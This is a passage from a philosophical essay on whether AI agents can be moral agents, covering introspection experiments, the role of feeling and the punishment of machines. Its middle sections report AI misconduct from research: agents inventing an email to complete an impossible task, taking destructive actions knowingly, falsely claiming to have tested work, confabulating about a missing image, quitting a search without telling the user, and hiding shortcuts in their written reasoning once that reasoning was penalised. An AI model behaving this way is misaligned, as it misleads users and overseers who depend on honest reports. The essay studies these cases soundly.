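Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, argues that language models already have a degree of moral agency and even free will. Porter follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that an agent can have free will even if every choice has a cause, as long as it can respond to reasons and act on its values. Porter gave models moral dilemmas, then introduced a personal relationship or social pressure, or prompted them to reconsider. Porter also removed randomness from the models' output, so that the same prompt would always produce the same answer. The models weighed the options and revised their choices in response to new information and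 to inconsistencies in their own answers. Porter concludes that moral agency comes in degrees and doesn't require consciousness.

The experiment can't support this much. Porter's hypothesis would have failed if the models' answers had stayed the same, but an answer can change for bad reasons. A judge might change her verdict because of new evidence or because the defendant's brother is shouting at her, and only the evidence is a good reason. A model that agreed with whoever spoke last would also revise its answers under social pressure. To test whether a model responds to good reasons, an experimenter would have to add some facts that should change the answer and some that shouldn't. Porter also lists "psychological discomfort" at one's own inconsistency among the requirements, and a model's written answers can't show that it has any.

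Discussing a dilemma is also different from facing one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a test of conduct. Testers gave the agent an office task that they had made impossible, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. The agent should have told the user about the problem, but it sometimes wrote the missing email itself and sent it. The testers found that changing the agent's instructions could reduce this behaviour. A norm in the instructions can therefore change what the agent does, as accountability requires. However, the agent doesn't always follow the norm, and Mythos 5 improvised like this slightly more often than two earlier Claude models, whatever its instructions.

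Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it was aware of transgressing. If it was aware, the sleepwalker's excuse doesn't apply to those actions. The model would be more like the thief who knows that his victim is poor and takes her bag anyway. Part of the evidence comes from a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. Anthropic warns that this tool can hallucinate, and that a description of rule-breaking shows only that the model associates its situation with rule-breaking, not that it is reasoning about it.

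### Knowing its own tendencies

A person who knows he has a short temper can leave the room before an argument starts, and a model could use similar knowledge about itself. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models have such knowledge by training them to behave in a particular way, such as making risky decisions, and then asking them about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, report that the models could describe the tendencies they had acquired, and count this among the abilities that appear without explicit training for the task.

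In another experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, so the first model must have had some information that the second lacked. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the first model may simply have run through the imagined situation and reported the result. Similarly, a person can find out whether a joke would make her laugh by telling it to herself, without inspecting her sense of humour.

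Some models that learned to give different features of a problem randomly chosen weights then reported those weights accurately. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that these models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing their own decisions. This distinction matters less for accountability than for introspection, because a model that has learned that it takes risks could check its plans more carefully, however it came to know this. But Betley and colleagues' result doesn't establish that a model will use its self-knowledge in this way.

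Knowing one's limits is also useful, but the evidence on whether current systems know theirs is mixed. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the exact command for a software tool that had not appeared in its training. When the model could not look the answer up, it admitted in every test case that it didn't know. When the user supplied a colleague's subtly wrong example, the model was more likely than its predecessor to run the command first and correct it afterwards. Anthropic also reports a case in engineering work where the model claimed to have tested something from end to end when it had not. The model could have avoided this false claim without introspection.

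### Injected thoughts

It is hard to check a model's statements about its internal states, because models have learned from human writing how people talk about theirs. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a way around this in tests the company first published in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes putting a known state into the model and seeing whether it reports that state:

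1. He recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust.
2. He told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. While the model processed the question and answered, he added the concept to the activations in one layer.
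4. He counted a success only if the model answered yes and correctly identified the concept, and did so before the word had appeared in its answer. Otherwise it could have found out by reading its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same concepts didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so the injections weren't simply making it agreeable. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it answered that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected its choice of words, but it hadn't identified the concept as an intrusion. Information can steer behaviour in this way without being available for reasoning.

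Another of Lindsey's tests examined whether a model can tell that an act is its own. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. The model apparently checks an output against what it was representing beforehand, much as a robot might compare its arm's movement with a record of its commands. This check can fail, since the injection led the model to accept a word it had not chosen.

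Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". When he asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. He tested models from 2025, though, and the most capable ones did best, so the low rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but never identified the concept more than 13.9% of the time. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its guess was "apple" in 74.8% of cases, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models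 detect that something is odd and then make up what it is.

Qwen's answers to some of Lederman and Mahowald's other questions weaken the evidence that it detects injections. At one of the layers where detection worked best, Qwen claimed under injection to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald think some genuine detection remains. At many other layers, the model was as ready to report an injection into a different model as into itself, which suggests that the injection merely made it say yes to questions of this kind.

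Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect injections specifically. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has injected something, so the model can answer correctly by detecting that something is unusual, without identifying the cause. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

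Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to learn to predict features of their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so the models could have succeeded without consulting their internal states. The researchers conclude that these tests haven't shown that models can introspect, not that models can't.

There is some evidence that a real mechanism lets models detect injected concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this detection through the layers of open models. Some features respond to an injected concept and suppress features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers. A version of the model Gemma that had learned only to continue text reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether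 or not there was one. Gemma could tell the difference only after later training on which of two answers is better. Macar and colleagues also found that models have more of this ability than they show by default.

This mechanism may still be what Singh and colleagues call generic anomaly detection. Even that could be useful to an agent. A nurse who feels that something is wrong with a prescription can stop and reread the label, even if she cannot say what is wrong. But if she must explain why she gave the drug, that feeling helps little, and a confident guess would make things worse.

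### Information the model carries but can't report

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that finding a fact in a model's activations does not establish that the model is aware of it. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the answer in the activations.

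Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among nine sentences. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%. The information was there nearly from the start, but the model had to learn to use it in its answers. The finished model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change at a slightly later layer.

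Early in training, the model resembles the self-driving car that records a cyclist in a log its planner can't read. An outside expert could find the information, but the system couldn't use it to answer a question. The probe did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights, which nobody would say was aware of anything.

In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the finished models also seemed to carry information that they failed to report. When they wrongly answered that there was no injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than in trials without one, but later layers reversed this. An agent may still be able to use information that it can't report, just as a person can act sensibly on a fact that she struggles to put into words. To find out whether an agent can use a fact in choosing what to do, researchers would have to test its choices as well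 as its answers.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is not always an accurate record of why they answered as they did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The rest of the time, the reasoning presented the answer as if the model had reached it some other way.

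Training can widen this gap. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this didn't mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

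These figures have two possible explanations, and the model's written reasoning alone can't show which is right. The model may have registered that it was taking a shortcut and left this out of its reasoning. The information could then still be available for a decision, and leaving it out would not excuse the model. Or the model may have no longer recognized the shortcut as one. It then might not be able to weigh the shortcut against any norm, and the blame would belong to whoever trained it that way.

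People are often wrong about their reasons too. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had mattered. Psychologists call this confabulation, an invented explanation that the speaker sincerely believes. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found something similar in language models. They showed the models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

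Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account of introspection, in which a person does detect something unusual in her thinking but then makes up what it is. Singh and colleagues add that people who seem to know how well they have memorised something may be judging by how familiar it feels.

It would be unfair to excuse or exclude machines because they can't identify everything that influenced them. The hurried seminary students couldn't either, and those who noticed the sick man were still accountable. A shopper who misjudges why she chose a pair of stockings still knows whether she paid for them. Accountability requires this kind of information about the act, and information about the reasons for and against it.

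Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos 5 was asked about an image that had been replaced by a placeholder. The model described the image in detail, with no sign of confusion, but a tool that translates its activations into text repeatedly produced descriptions of fabrication at those points. If these readings are wrong, the model was confabulating. If they are right, it was bluffing, and its network contained information about the fabrication that could have stopped it.

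In another case, someone asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively. It made one search, reported that there was nothing relevant, and stopped. The tool's readings suggested that the model may have stopped because it wrongly believed it was about to run out of tokens (pieces of text), though it had 2.43 million left. The user received no hint of this. A human assistant who stopped early because she misread the clock could usually say so.

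### How current systems meet the standard

Current language-model agents meet the requirements of the informational component, and the further one of identifying an act as their own, to different degrees:

| Requirement | Facts in the agent's text | Facts about its internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the fact | Usually met, with failures such as claiming to have run a test | Often met, in the sense that researchers can find a trace |
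| Bringing it into reasoning | Usually met | Unreliable, even when someone asks directly |
| Combining it with norms and aims | Met in conversation, less reliably in action | Little evidence |
| Changing the act in time | Sometimes met, as when instructions reduce improper workarounds | Little evidence |
| Identifying the act as its own | Easy when the text records who did what | Unreliable, since an injected concept can mislead the model |

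Current AI systems most clearly lack dependable access to the causes of their choices, but people lack it too. The left-hand column matters more for accountability, and current systems do fairly well on it. When Bello and Bridewell compared AI agents to a sleepwalker in 2017, they meant programs that couldn't consider a norm at all. An agent that can explain why it shouldn't invent an email, and invents fewer of them when its instructions discourage it, is not in the condition of a sleepwalker like Kenneth Parks.

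It is harder to tell whether its remaining failures are lapses in a working capacity, like Randy's, or signs that the capacity isn't there. Meertens and colleagues distinguish awareness as a standing capacity from awareness as a momentary state, and a single good answer is evidence only of the momentary state. To establish the capacity, researchers would have to put an agent in many unfamiliar situations, change one morally important fact at a time, such as whether a file is the only copy of someone's photographs, and count how often the agent's choice changes as it should. The experiments on injected thoughts measure something else, so their low success rates don't show that an agent would fail this test.

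## Acting on moral reasons without feeling

An agent that passed such a test and could explain its choices might still feel nothing when it helped or hurt someone. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be acting for moral reasons or only doing what someone with moral reasons would do.

Philosophers often discuss acting on moral reasons without feeling by imagining a philosophical zombie, usually a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that has no conscious experience. A nurse's zombie copy would comfort her patients, complain about her shifts and cry at funerals, but would feel nothing. Philosophers mainly use zombies to argue against physicalism, the theory that everything is physical. They reason that if such a copy is possible, experience must be something more than the body. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether a zombie that gives to charity and sometimes betrays its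 friends could be a moral agent. She thinks it could not.

For this purpose, the zombie only has to function like a person, whatever it is made of. Some philosophers think even this is impossible, because anything that functioned exactly like a person would also feel what a person feels. If they are right, no machine could be a complete zombie, but one with only the functions that moral agency needs might still feel nothing.

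The zombie nurse meets every requirement of the informational component and knows that its acts are its own. If it is still not a moral agent, usable information is not enough for moral agency. Even if it is one, information alone may not be enough, because the zombie also has a nurse's aims and moral concepts. The Space Invaders program has usable information without either, and nobody thinks it is a moral agent. Moral agency therefore requires something besides information, and the dispute is about whether that includes feeling.

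### The case for feeling

Kenneth Himma starts from what he takes to be the usual account of moral agency. His argument in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong.
2. To know right from wrong, it must have moral concepts, grasp basic principles, identify the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.
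3. Each of these capacities presupposes consciousness.
4. So only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

One of Himma's clear cases is setting fire to a person, which a moral agent must be able to recognise as murder. Himma admits that the first two premises don't mention consciousness, so his argument depends on the third. Semler reports that Himma thinks deliberation and understanding require consciousness. But a chatbot can already tell that setting fire to someone is wrong and name the rule against it. Himma could reply that the chatbot doesn't really understand the rule, but if his only reason is that it isn't conscious, he is assuming what he set out to prove. His other argument, about praise and censure, concerns how others should treat an agent, not whether it can act for moral reasons.

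Raffaele Rodogno offers a more specific reason to think that moral concepts require feeling. According to Semler, he argues that nobody can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly without being able to judge when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares it to the concept "red". A blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light from whatever she touches could sort tomatoes by ripeness and draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But Rodogno argues that she couldn't grasp how colours affect people's moods, because that effect depends on how colours look. In the same way, a being without moral emotions might sort acts into right and wrong and still miss part of what "wrong" means.

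Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser came to the subject through autonomous weapons. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their first argument, that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could reduce moral judgment to a complete list of principles, which nobody can do. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who held that any set of rules, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. They leave open whether moral judgment requires phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom or something else, because they think a programmed machine can't have any of these.

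This argument has become less convincing. *Should we stop killer robots?* already objected that a program can infer its own principles from many examples. Nobody wrote the rules by which a current language model distinguishes a white lie from fraud, so if the model misjudges a case, the reason is not that a programmer did not list it.

Their second argument still stands after this change. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply that disputes the argument, summarises it as follows: even if autonomous weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do, it would be wrong to use them in war, because they can't act for the right reasons. In a later chapter with Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Purves attribute this inability to robots' lack of consciousness, but Semler objects that they don't explain why consciousness is needed.

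One might try to explain it with a distinction that Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, draws between the reasons why someone does something and the reasons for which he does it. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence, but he didn't stay away for that reason. A robot's programming and surroundings explain its behaviour in this first way. Véliz denies that a robot can have reasons of the second kind. If a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy groceries, she argues, the fact that the woman is struggling is only an instruction for it. Her argument has this form:

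1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must act on something that matters to it.
2. Nothing can matter to a being that can't feel.
3. Zombies and algorithms can't feel.
4. So they can't act for moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

Véliz uses "feeling" to mean sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain. A being that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be phenomenally conscious, but it would not meet her requirement. She thinks the "values" of a program that feels nothing are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

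Many of Véliz's objections to algorithms have little to do with feeling. She points out that a killer robot can't become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its actions, and that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. This was a fair description of most programs in 2021. Today, if a user gives an agent built on a language model a reason not to delete a file, the agent will often leave the file alone. A zombie functions just like a human being, so it could become a pacifist just as easily. The case against zombies therefore depends entirely on the first two premises.

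### Four capacities without feeling

Jen Semler imagines that engineers have asked philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent, and that the engineers can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She assumes that a moral agent needs access consciousness. She considers four capacities that the robot would need and argues that it could have them all.

The first capacity is intentional action. On the standard theory, an act is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and this leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. Desires are harder, because wanting something often does feel like something. In Semler's best example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she need not feel anything in wanting it.

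Semler says she only has to show that some beliefs, desires and intentions lack feeling. That isn't quite enough, because Kaitlyn and Thea can both feel. A person can go without food on any particular day of the year, but not on every day. Similarly, any particular desire might lack feeling even if a being that had never felt anything could have no desires at all. Semler's better argument relies on a widely held view that defines a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. If this view is right, a machine could have desires.

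Moral agents also need moral concepts, and the hardest case Semler considers is the concept of pain. We can think about someone else's pain without feeling it. We know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler argues that an agent that knew all this, and lacked only the knowledge of how pain feels, could still work out its obligations. She thinks Rodogno sets the standard for having a concept too high. The blind woman plainly has the concept of red, even if she misses some of its connections, and she could learn many of those. She might infer, for example, that red suggests anger because people associate it with fire and blood.

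Semler seems right that one can have a concept without grasping all of it. Rodogno could reply that the blind woman depends on sighted people, who can check her device if it breaks. A being without moral emotions might depend on others' moral judgments in the same way, and have no way to correct those judgments if they were all wrong. But people can also correct moral mistakes by reasoning. Someone who had never felt sorry for a slave could notice that the usual defences of slavery would justify enslaving the people who offered them.

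The third capacity is reasons-responsiveness, which Semler divides into noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and changing one's decisions accordingly. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a man may know that causing pain is a reason against an act but read faces so badly that he doesn't notice when he is causing it. Semler's main example is an agent that believes it is right to help a stranger, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. She says this agent acts for a moral reason in the same way that it would answer the phone in order to talk to a friend.

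Semler's account suggests a way to test Véliz's robot. If its program only links heavy bags to an offer of help, it will keep offering even when the woman explains that she is carrying the bags to build up her strength after an operation. A better robot would leave her alone but offer again if she started to stumble. This second robot is responding to the considerations that make help worth giving, so it would be odd to say that it was only following an instruction about bags.

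Semler accepts that people often feel the force of a reason and that this usually helps them. But feelings can also mislead them. A juror who finds the defendant repulsive may still acquit him because the evidence is weak, so she responds to the right reason despite her feelings. She might also have a feeling that favors fairness, but it isn't obvious that her verdict would be less praiseworthy if she had felt only disgust.

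### What moral understanding involves

The fourth capacity is moral understanding. A man who looked up every decision in a moral rulebook might recognise reasons and act on them without understanding why they were reasons. To say what he lacks, Semler uses a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose a plumber told an old man that his boiler was broken, when it was working perfectly, and charged him for a new one. Someone who understands why this was wrong can:

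1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong,
2. explain it in her own words,
3. conclude that it was wrong from the fact that the plumber lied to get the money,
4. draw the same conclusion about a garage that lies to a driver about her brakes,
5. give the right explanation when told that the plumber acted wrongly, and
6. do the same for the garage.

Semler argues that these are abilities to reason and to apply moral concepts to new situations, so none of them requires feeling. Current chatbots can do all six in a simple case like this. But she says only that these abilities are necessary for understanding, not that they are sufficient, so understanding might also require a seventh ability that does require feeling. Her larger argument has the same gap, since a moral agent might need a fifth capacity. She recognises this and invites her opponents to name one.

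Semler's strongest example of understanding is a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that it acted wrongly, can say why, and offers to compensate the victim. It lacks only the knowledge of what it is like to be harmed, and she asks why this should stop anyone from holding it responsible.

The example is persuasive, but it can't settle the question, because philosophers define the zombie as something that behaves like a person who understands. Anyone who already thinks understanding involves feeling will say the zombie only seems to understand. Véliz's opposing claim, that zombies are incoherent as moral agents, has the same weakness, since it follows only if feeling is necessary.

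### Psychopathy and autism

Real people who differ in how they respond to others' feelings might provide better evidence. Philosophers who use this evidence distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, the tendency to feel it too. They usually describe the groups like this:

| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| People with psychopathy | High | Low |
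| Autistic people | Low | High |
| A zombie | Same as the person it copies | None |

Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but can deliberate and make moral judgments, so moral agency doesn't require empathy. Elisa Aaltola used the pattern in the table to argue that affective empathy is the kind that matters, since autistic people have it and psychopaths don't. If the table is right, Kennett's argument has little bearing on machines without feeling, because autistic people have the kind of empathy that such machines would lack. The table is only a rough generalisation about two very varied groups.

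Véliz uses psychopaths to show that general intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and report what others consider right and wrong, but they show no genuine remorse. She follows Neil Levy in concluding that they are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. But Levy also holds that responsibility doesn't require experience, so one can accept his view of psychopaths without accepting Véliz's view of machines.

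Semler suggests two other explanations for psychopaths' behavior. They may understand morality well enough and choose to ignore it, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones. Or they may fall short of moral agency because of other problems, such as difficulty governing their conduct rationally. In either case, their lack of affective empathy wouldn't determine whether they are moral agents.

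The evidence is limited mainly because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain. Véliz answers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous, so insensitivity to their own pain may make them less sensitive to other people's. That is possible, but a correlation among people who all feel some pain can't show what a being that felt none would be like. Something else, such as unusual fearlessness, could also explain both the pain tolerance and the callousness.

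Most children learn about right and wrong partly through sympathy and guilt, so a child who feels these only weakly lacks one of the usual ways of learning. A machine might learn in a way that never depended on them. Psychopathy is therefore weak evidence about moral agents in general, even though it is good evidence that emotions matter to human moral development.

### Whether some pleasure and pain is necessary

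Véliz thinks a moral agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain, which serves as an "internal moral lab". When we consider hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch. A being with no such memories couldn't do this. The agent doesn't need to have felt the same pain as the other person, since someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman's pain in labour. If a woman asked a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurt, and the zombie moved, Véliz doubts that it would be responding to her reason.

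Semler replies that people's own experience is often a poor guide to what others are going through. Mel has been sad, but she can't work out from this what depression is like, and a depressed friend could reasonably object if she claimed to know. People also recognise wrongs that they can't imagine suffering. Nobody knows what pain is like for an octopus, but we can understand why it is wrong to hurt one. Semler adds that if understanding required similar experience, a man could excuse how he treats women at work by saying that he has never been a woman. She cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that the important fact is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like.

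These examples show that an agent doesn't need the same experience as its victim to act on moral reasons, which Véliz already accepts. But everyone in Semler's examples can feel something, so, as she acknowledges, they don't show that an agent with no experience at all could do so.

A woman who has been deaf from birth drills holes in her wall at three in the morning, knowing that the noise will wake her neighbours. She is to blame, though she has never heard a faint sound from which she could imagine a loud one. Véliz could answer that the woman knows what it is like to be tired and annoyed. The example still shows that an agent can understand some harms without experiencing what causes them, so Véliz has to explain why pleasure and pain are different.

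There is a fairly good explanation. The woman can say that the drilling was wrong because it woke people up, which left them exhausted, and exhaustion feels awful. Many explanations of why a harm matters end with a feeling. The zombie could give the same answer, but it would have to take someone else's word that exhaustion feels awful. Hills's list comes from an article about moral testimony, which is roughly forming moral beliefs on someone else's word. Perhaps a being without feeling can know that pain feels bad only in this way, and so can never fully understand it.

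Even so, this would affect only some wrongs. If a man secretly reads his former wife's emails and she never finds out, he has wronged her without causing her any pain. A being that felt nothing could know that the emails were hers and that she hadn't agreed to let him read them. It could also understand why people need some control over who knows what about them.

Incomplete understanding does not always excuse an agent either. Suppose the zombie knows that stepping on the woman's foot puts her in a state she desperately wants to end, and that everyone who has been in this state calls it terrible. It stamps on her foot anyway, to get to the front of a queue. It would be strange to excuse the zombie because it had only other people's word that pain is bad.

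### Whether anything can matter to a zombie

Véliz could reply that the zombie might know all this without caring. She takes from David Hume the idea that moral action requires passions as well as beliefs. Semler answers that a desire can motivate moral action without being felt. A nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off, and it might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

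Semler also points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If some people do the right thing because it is right, she argues, moral motivation doesn't depend on feeling. That doesn't follow, because a feeling can motivate people without being their goal. A woman who pulls a stranger out of a river may do it out of compassion, without trying to gain a pleasant feeling or end an unpleasant one.

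The disagreement depends on what it means for something to matter to an agent. In one sense, other people's welfare matters to an agent if it looks out for threats to their welfare, gives up other aims to protect it, and keeps protecting it when doing so becomes inconvenient. A machine could meet this standard without feeling anything. In another sense, their welfare matters to an agent only if the agent minds when things go badly for them, and this does seem to require feeling. Véliz's first premise is plausible if "matter" has the first sense, and her second is plausible if it has the second, but her argument needs the word to mean the same thing in both premises.

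If Véliz insisted on the second sense throughout, she would have to say that nobody acts for a moral reason without being able to mind. A surgeon who has become numb after twenty years of operations may stay three extra hours because she isn't satisfied with a row of stitches. She seems to do this for her patient's sake, although she feels nothing for him. Véliz can reply that the surgeon is still able to feel, but would then have to explain why an ability that played no part in the decision determines whether the surgeon acted on a moral reason or followed an instruction.

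Semler's case is weakest where she has to show that a being with no history of feeling could have a real desire for other people's good. An engineer can write "protect patients" into a robot's list of aims, but that alone doesn't settle whether the robot wants its patients to be well. For the robot to want this, the aim would at least have to guide its actions in situations the engineer never thought of.

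### The burden of proof

Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. She also accepts that her argument won't convince people who base responsibility on emotions. But she thinks she has shifted the burden of proof to her opponents, who now have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough for understanding wrongness, and why knowing what some pain feels like would help an agent understand morality in general.

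Anyone who says that feeling is necessary for moral agency owes a reason. It isn't enough that every moral agent so far has had feelings, because every one of them has also had a heartbeat. The idea that a zombie must take the badness of pain on trust partly meets Semler's first demand, but not her second. But Semler also claims that engineers could in principle build a moral agent that feels nothing, and her opponents' failure to prove this impossible doesn't show that it is possible.

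In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, which Véliz and Hills supervised, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents because they have no mental states, and so can't act intentionally, and because they have only a minimal level of the moral competence they would need. Neither reason has to do with feeling. She submitted the thesis in January 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents of 2026. Véliz agrees that those earlier systems are not moral agents, but she and Semler disagree about what would make a machine one. Semler thinks it would be enough to build the missing capacities, while Véliz thinks the machine would have to become sentient, which might require a body.

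Véliz also claims that no agent will be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience. This is partly a prediction, and newer systems give some reason to doubt it. They identify ethical problems well in conversation, though they are less reliable when they act. If a machine did both reliably, Véliz would have to conclude that it was sentient, deny that its responses were adequate, or give up the claim.

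Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, places reflective self-consciousness at the centre of moral agency. This is the ability to make up one's own mind, notice when one's commitments conflict, correct them when they prove mistaken, and answer for them to others. Rousse suggests that moral agency depends on this ability rather than on bare experience. A cat, for example, may feel eager when it hears someone opening a tin, because the sound usually precedes a meal. But it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence that dinner is coming, and nobody holds it accountable for being wrong.

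These sound like things a machine might do without feeling anything, though Rousse doesn't say so. Rousse calls reflective self-consciousness an "experiential capacity" and borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase "giving a damn" for the attitude to truth it involves. A machine could give a damn in the sense that it kept checking its claims and withdrew those that proved false. If giving a damn also means minding when one is wrong, the machine would need feelings, and Véliz and Semler would disagree about truth for the same reasons they disagree about other people's pain.

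## Blaming and punishing an agent that feels nothing

Semler thinks a machine that feels nothing could act for moral reasons. Suppose a care robot of this kind decides that a rude patient can wait, and tidies the linen cupboard for an hour while she lies in pain. It knows that she is in pain and that it ought to help, and it could go to her. Her daughter is furious with it. A nurse who did this would deserve the daughter's anger, but some philosophers think the robot could not deserve it, however well it understood what it had done, because it can neither suffer nor feel sorry.

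### Sparrow's argument from punishment

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers might not be, because a system that learns and chooses for itself will sometimes do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares them to the parents of adult children. The commanding officer is responsible for a shell that lands off target, because he accepted that risk when he ordered the shot. But the more autonomously a weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame him for its choices.

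That leaves the machine. Sparrow's argument against holding it responsible runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is an appropriate target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward.
2. A machine can therefore be responsible only if it is possible to punish it.
3. Punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer.
4. Machines can't suffer in the way this requires.
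5. So machines can't be morally responsible.

Sparrow considers whether a court could punish a guilty robot by docking its wages, locking it up, sending electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroying it. He argues that these measures might satisfy people's desire for revenge but would be punishment only if the robot suffered. It wouldn't help to tell a grieving relative that the robot's gears had gone without oil, or that it had been unable to play chess online. For a measure to count as punishment, we would also have to feel, if the robot turned out to be innocent, that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

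Sparrow believes no machine will ever meet this standard, but he doesn't try to prove it. He points out that a machine that did meet it would be a moral person, so its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death. Armies want autonomous weapons largely to avoid losing soldiers, and a machine they could properly punish would defeat that purpose.

He also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not fit to be punished because they don't fully understand what they are doing. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because child soldiers can suffer and are excused by their lack of understanding, whereas the care robot understands but can't suffer.

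The third premise is also an assumption, as Sparrow acknowledges. A homeless man may break a shop window in November because he would rather spend the winter in a warm cell. The court that sends him there punishes him, even if he enjoys it. Sparrow could reply that the man is capable of suffering, but would then need to explain why this capacity matters when the punishment doesn't make him suffer. If punishing an agent means depriving it, because of what it did, of something it is trying to get, then one could punish a robot with aims of its own. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley replies to Sparrow's argument, calling it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

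The first premise moves quickly from blame to punishment. Randy owes Al an apology for the forgotten bourbon, but nobody thinks Al may fine him. One can close the gap between blame and punishment by treating resentment as a mild punishment, but then the argument depends on whether blame has to hurt.

### Blame that nobody feels

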